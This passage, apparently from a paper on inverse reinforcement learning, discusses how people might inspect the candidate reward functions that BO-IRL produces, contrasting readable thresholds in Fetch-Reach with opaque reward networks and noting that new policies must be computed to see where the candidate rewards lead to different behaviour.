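Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that people inspect the candidate reward functions, though they did not test how well people do this. A person may know things about the task that the demonstrations do not show. In Fetch-Reach, anyone who knew that the gripper had to touch the target could have read each reward function's threshold and rejected those with a wide one. A reward network with thousands of weights has no such readable parameter, so the user would have to watch the policies it produces.

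The policies that BO-IRL has already computed will often look alike in the original task, as those for w = 2 and w = 3 do in the driver's first town. To see where the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, the user has to compute a new policy for each one in the places where the robot will work.
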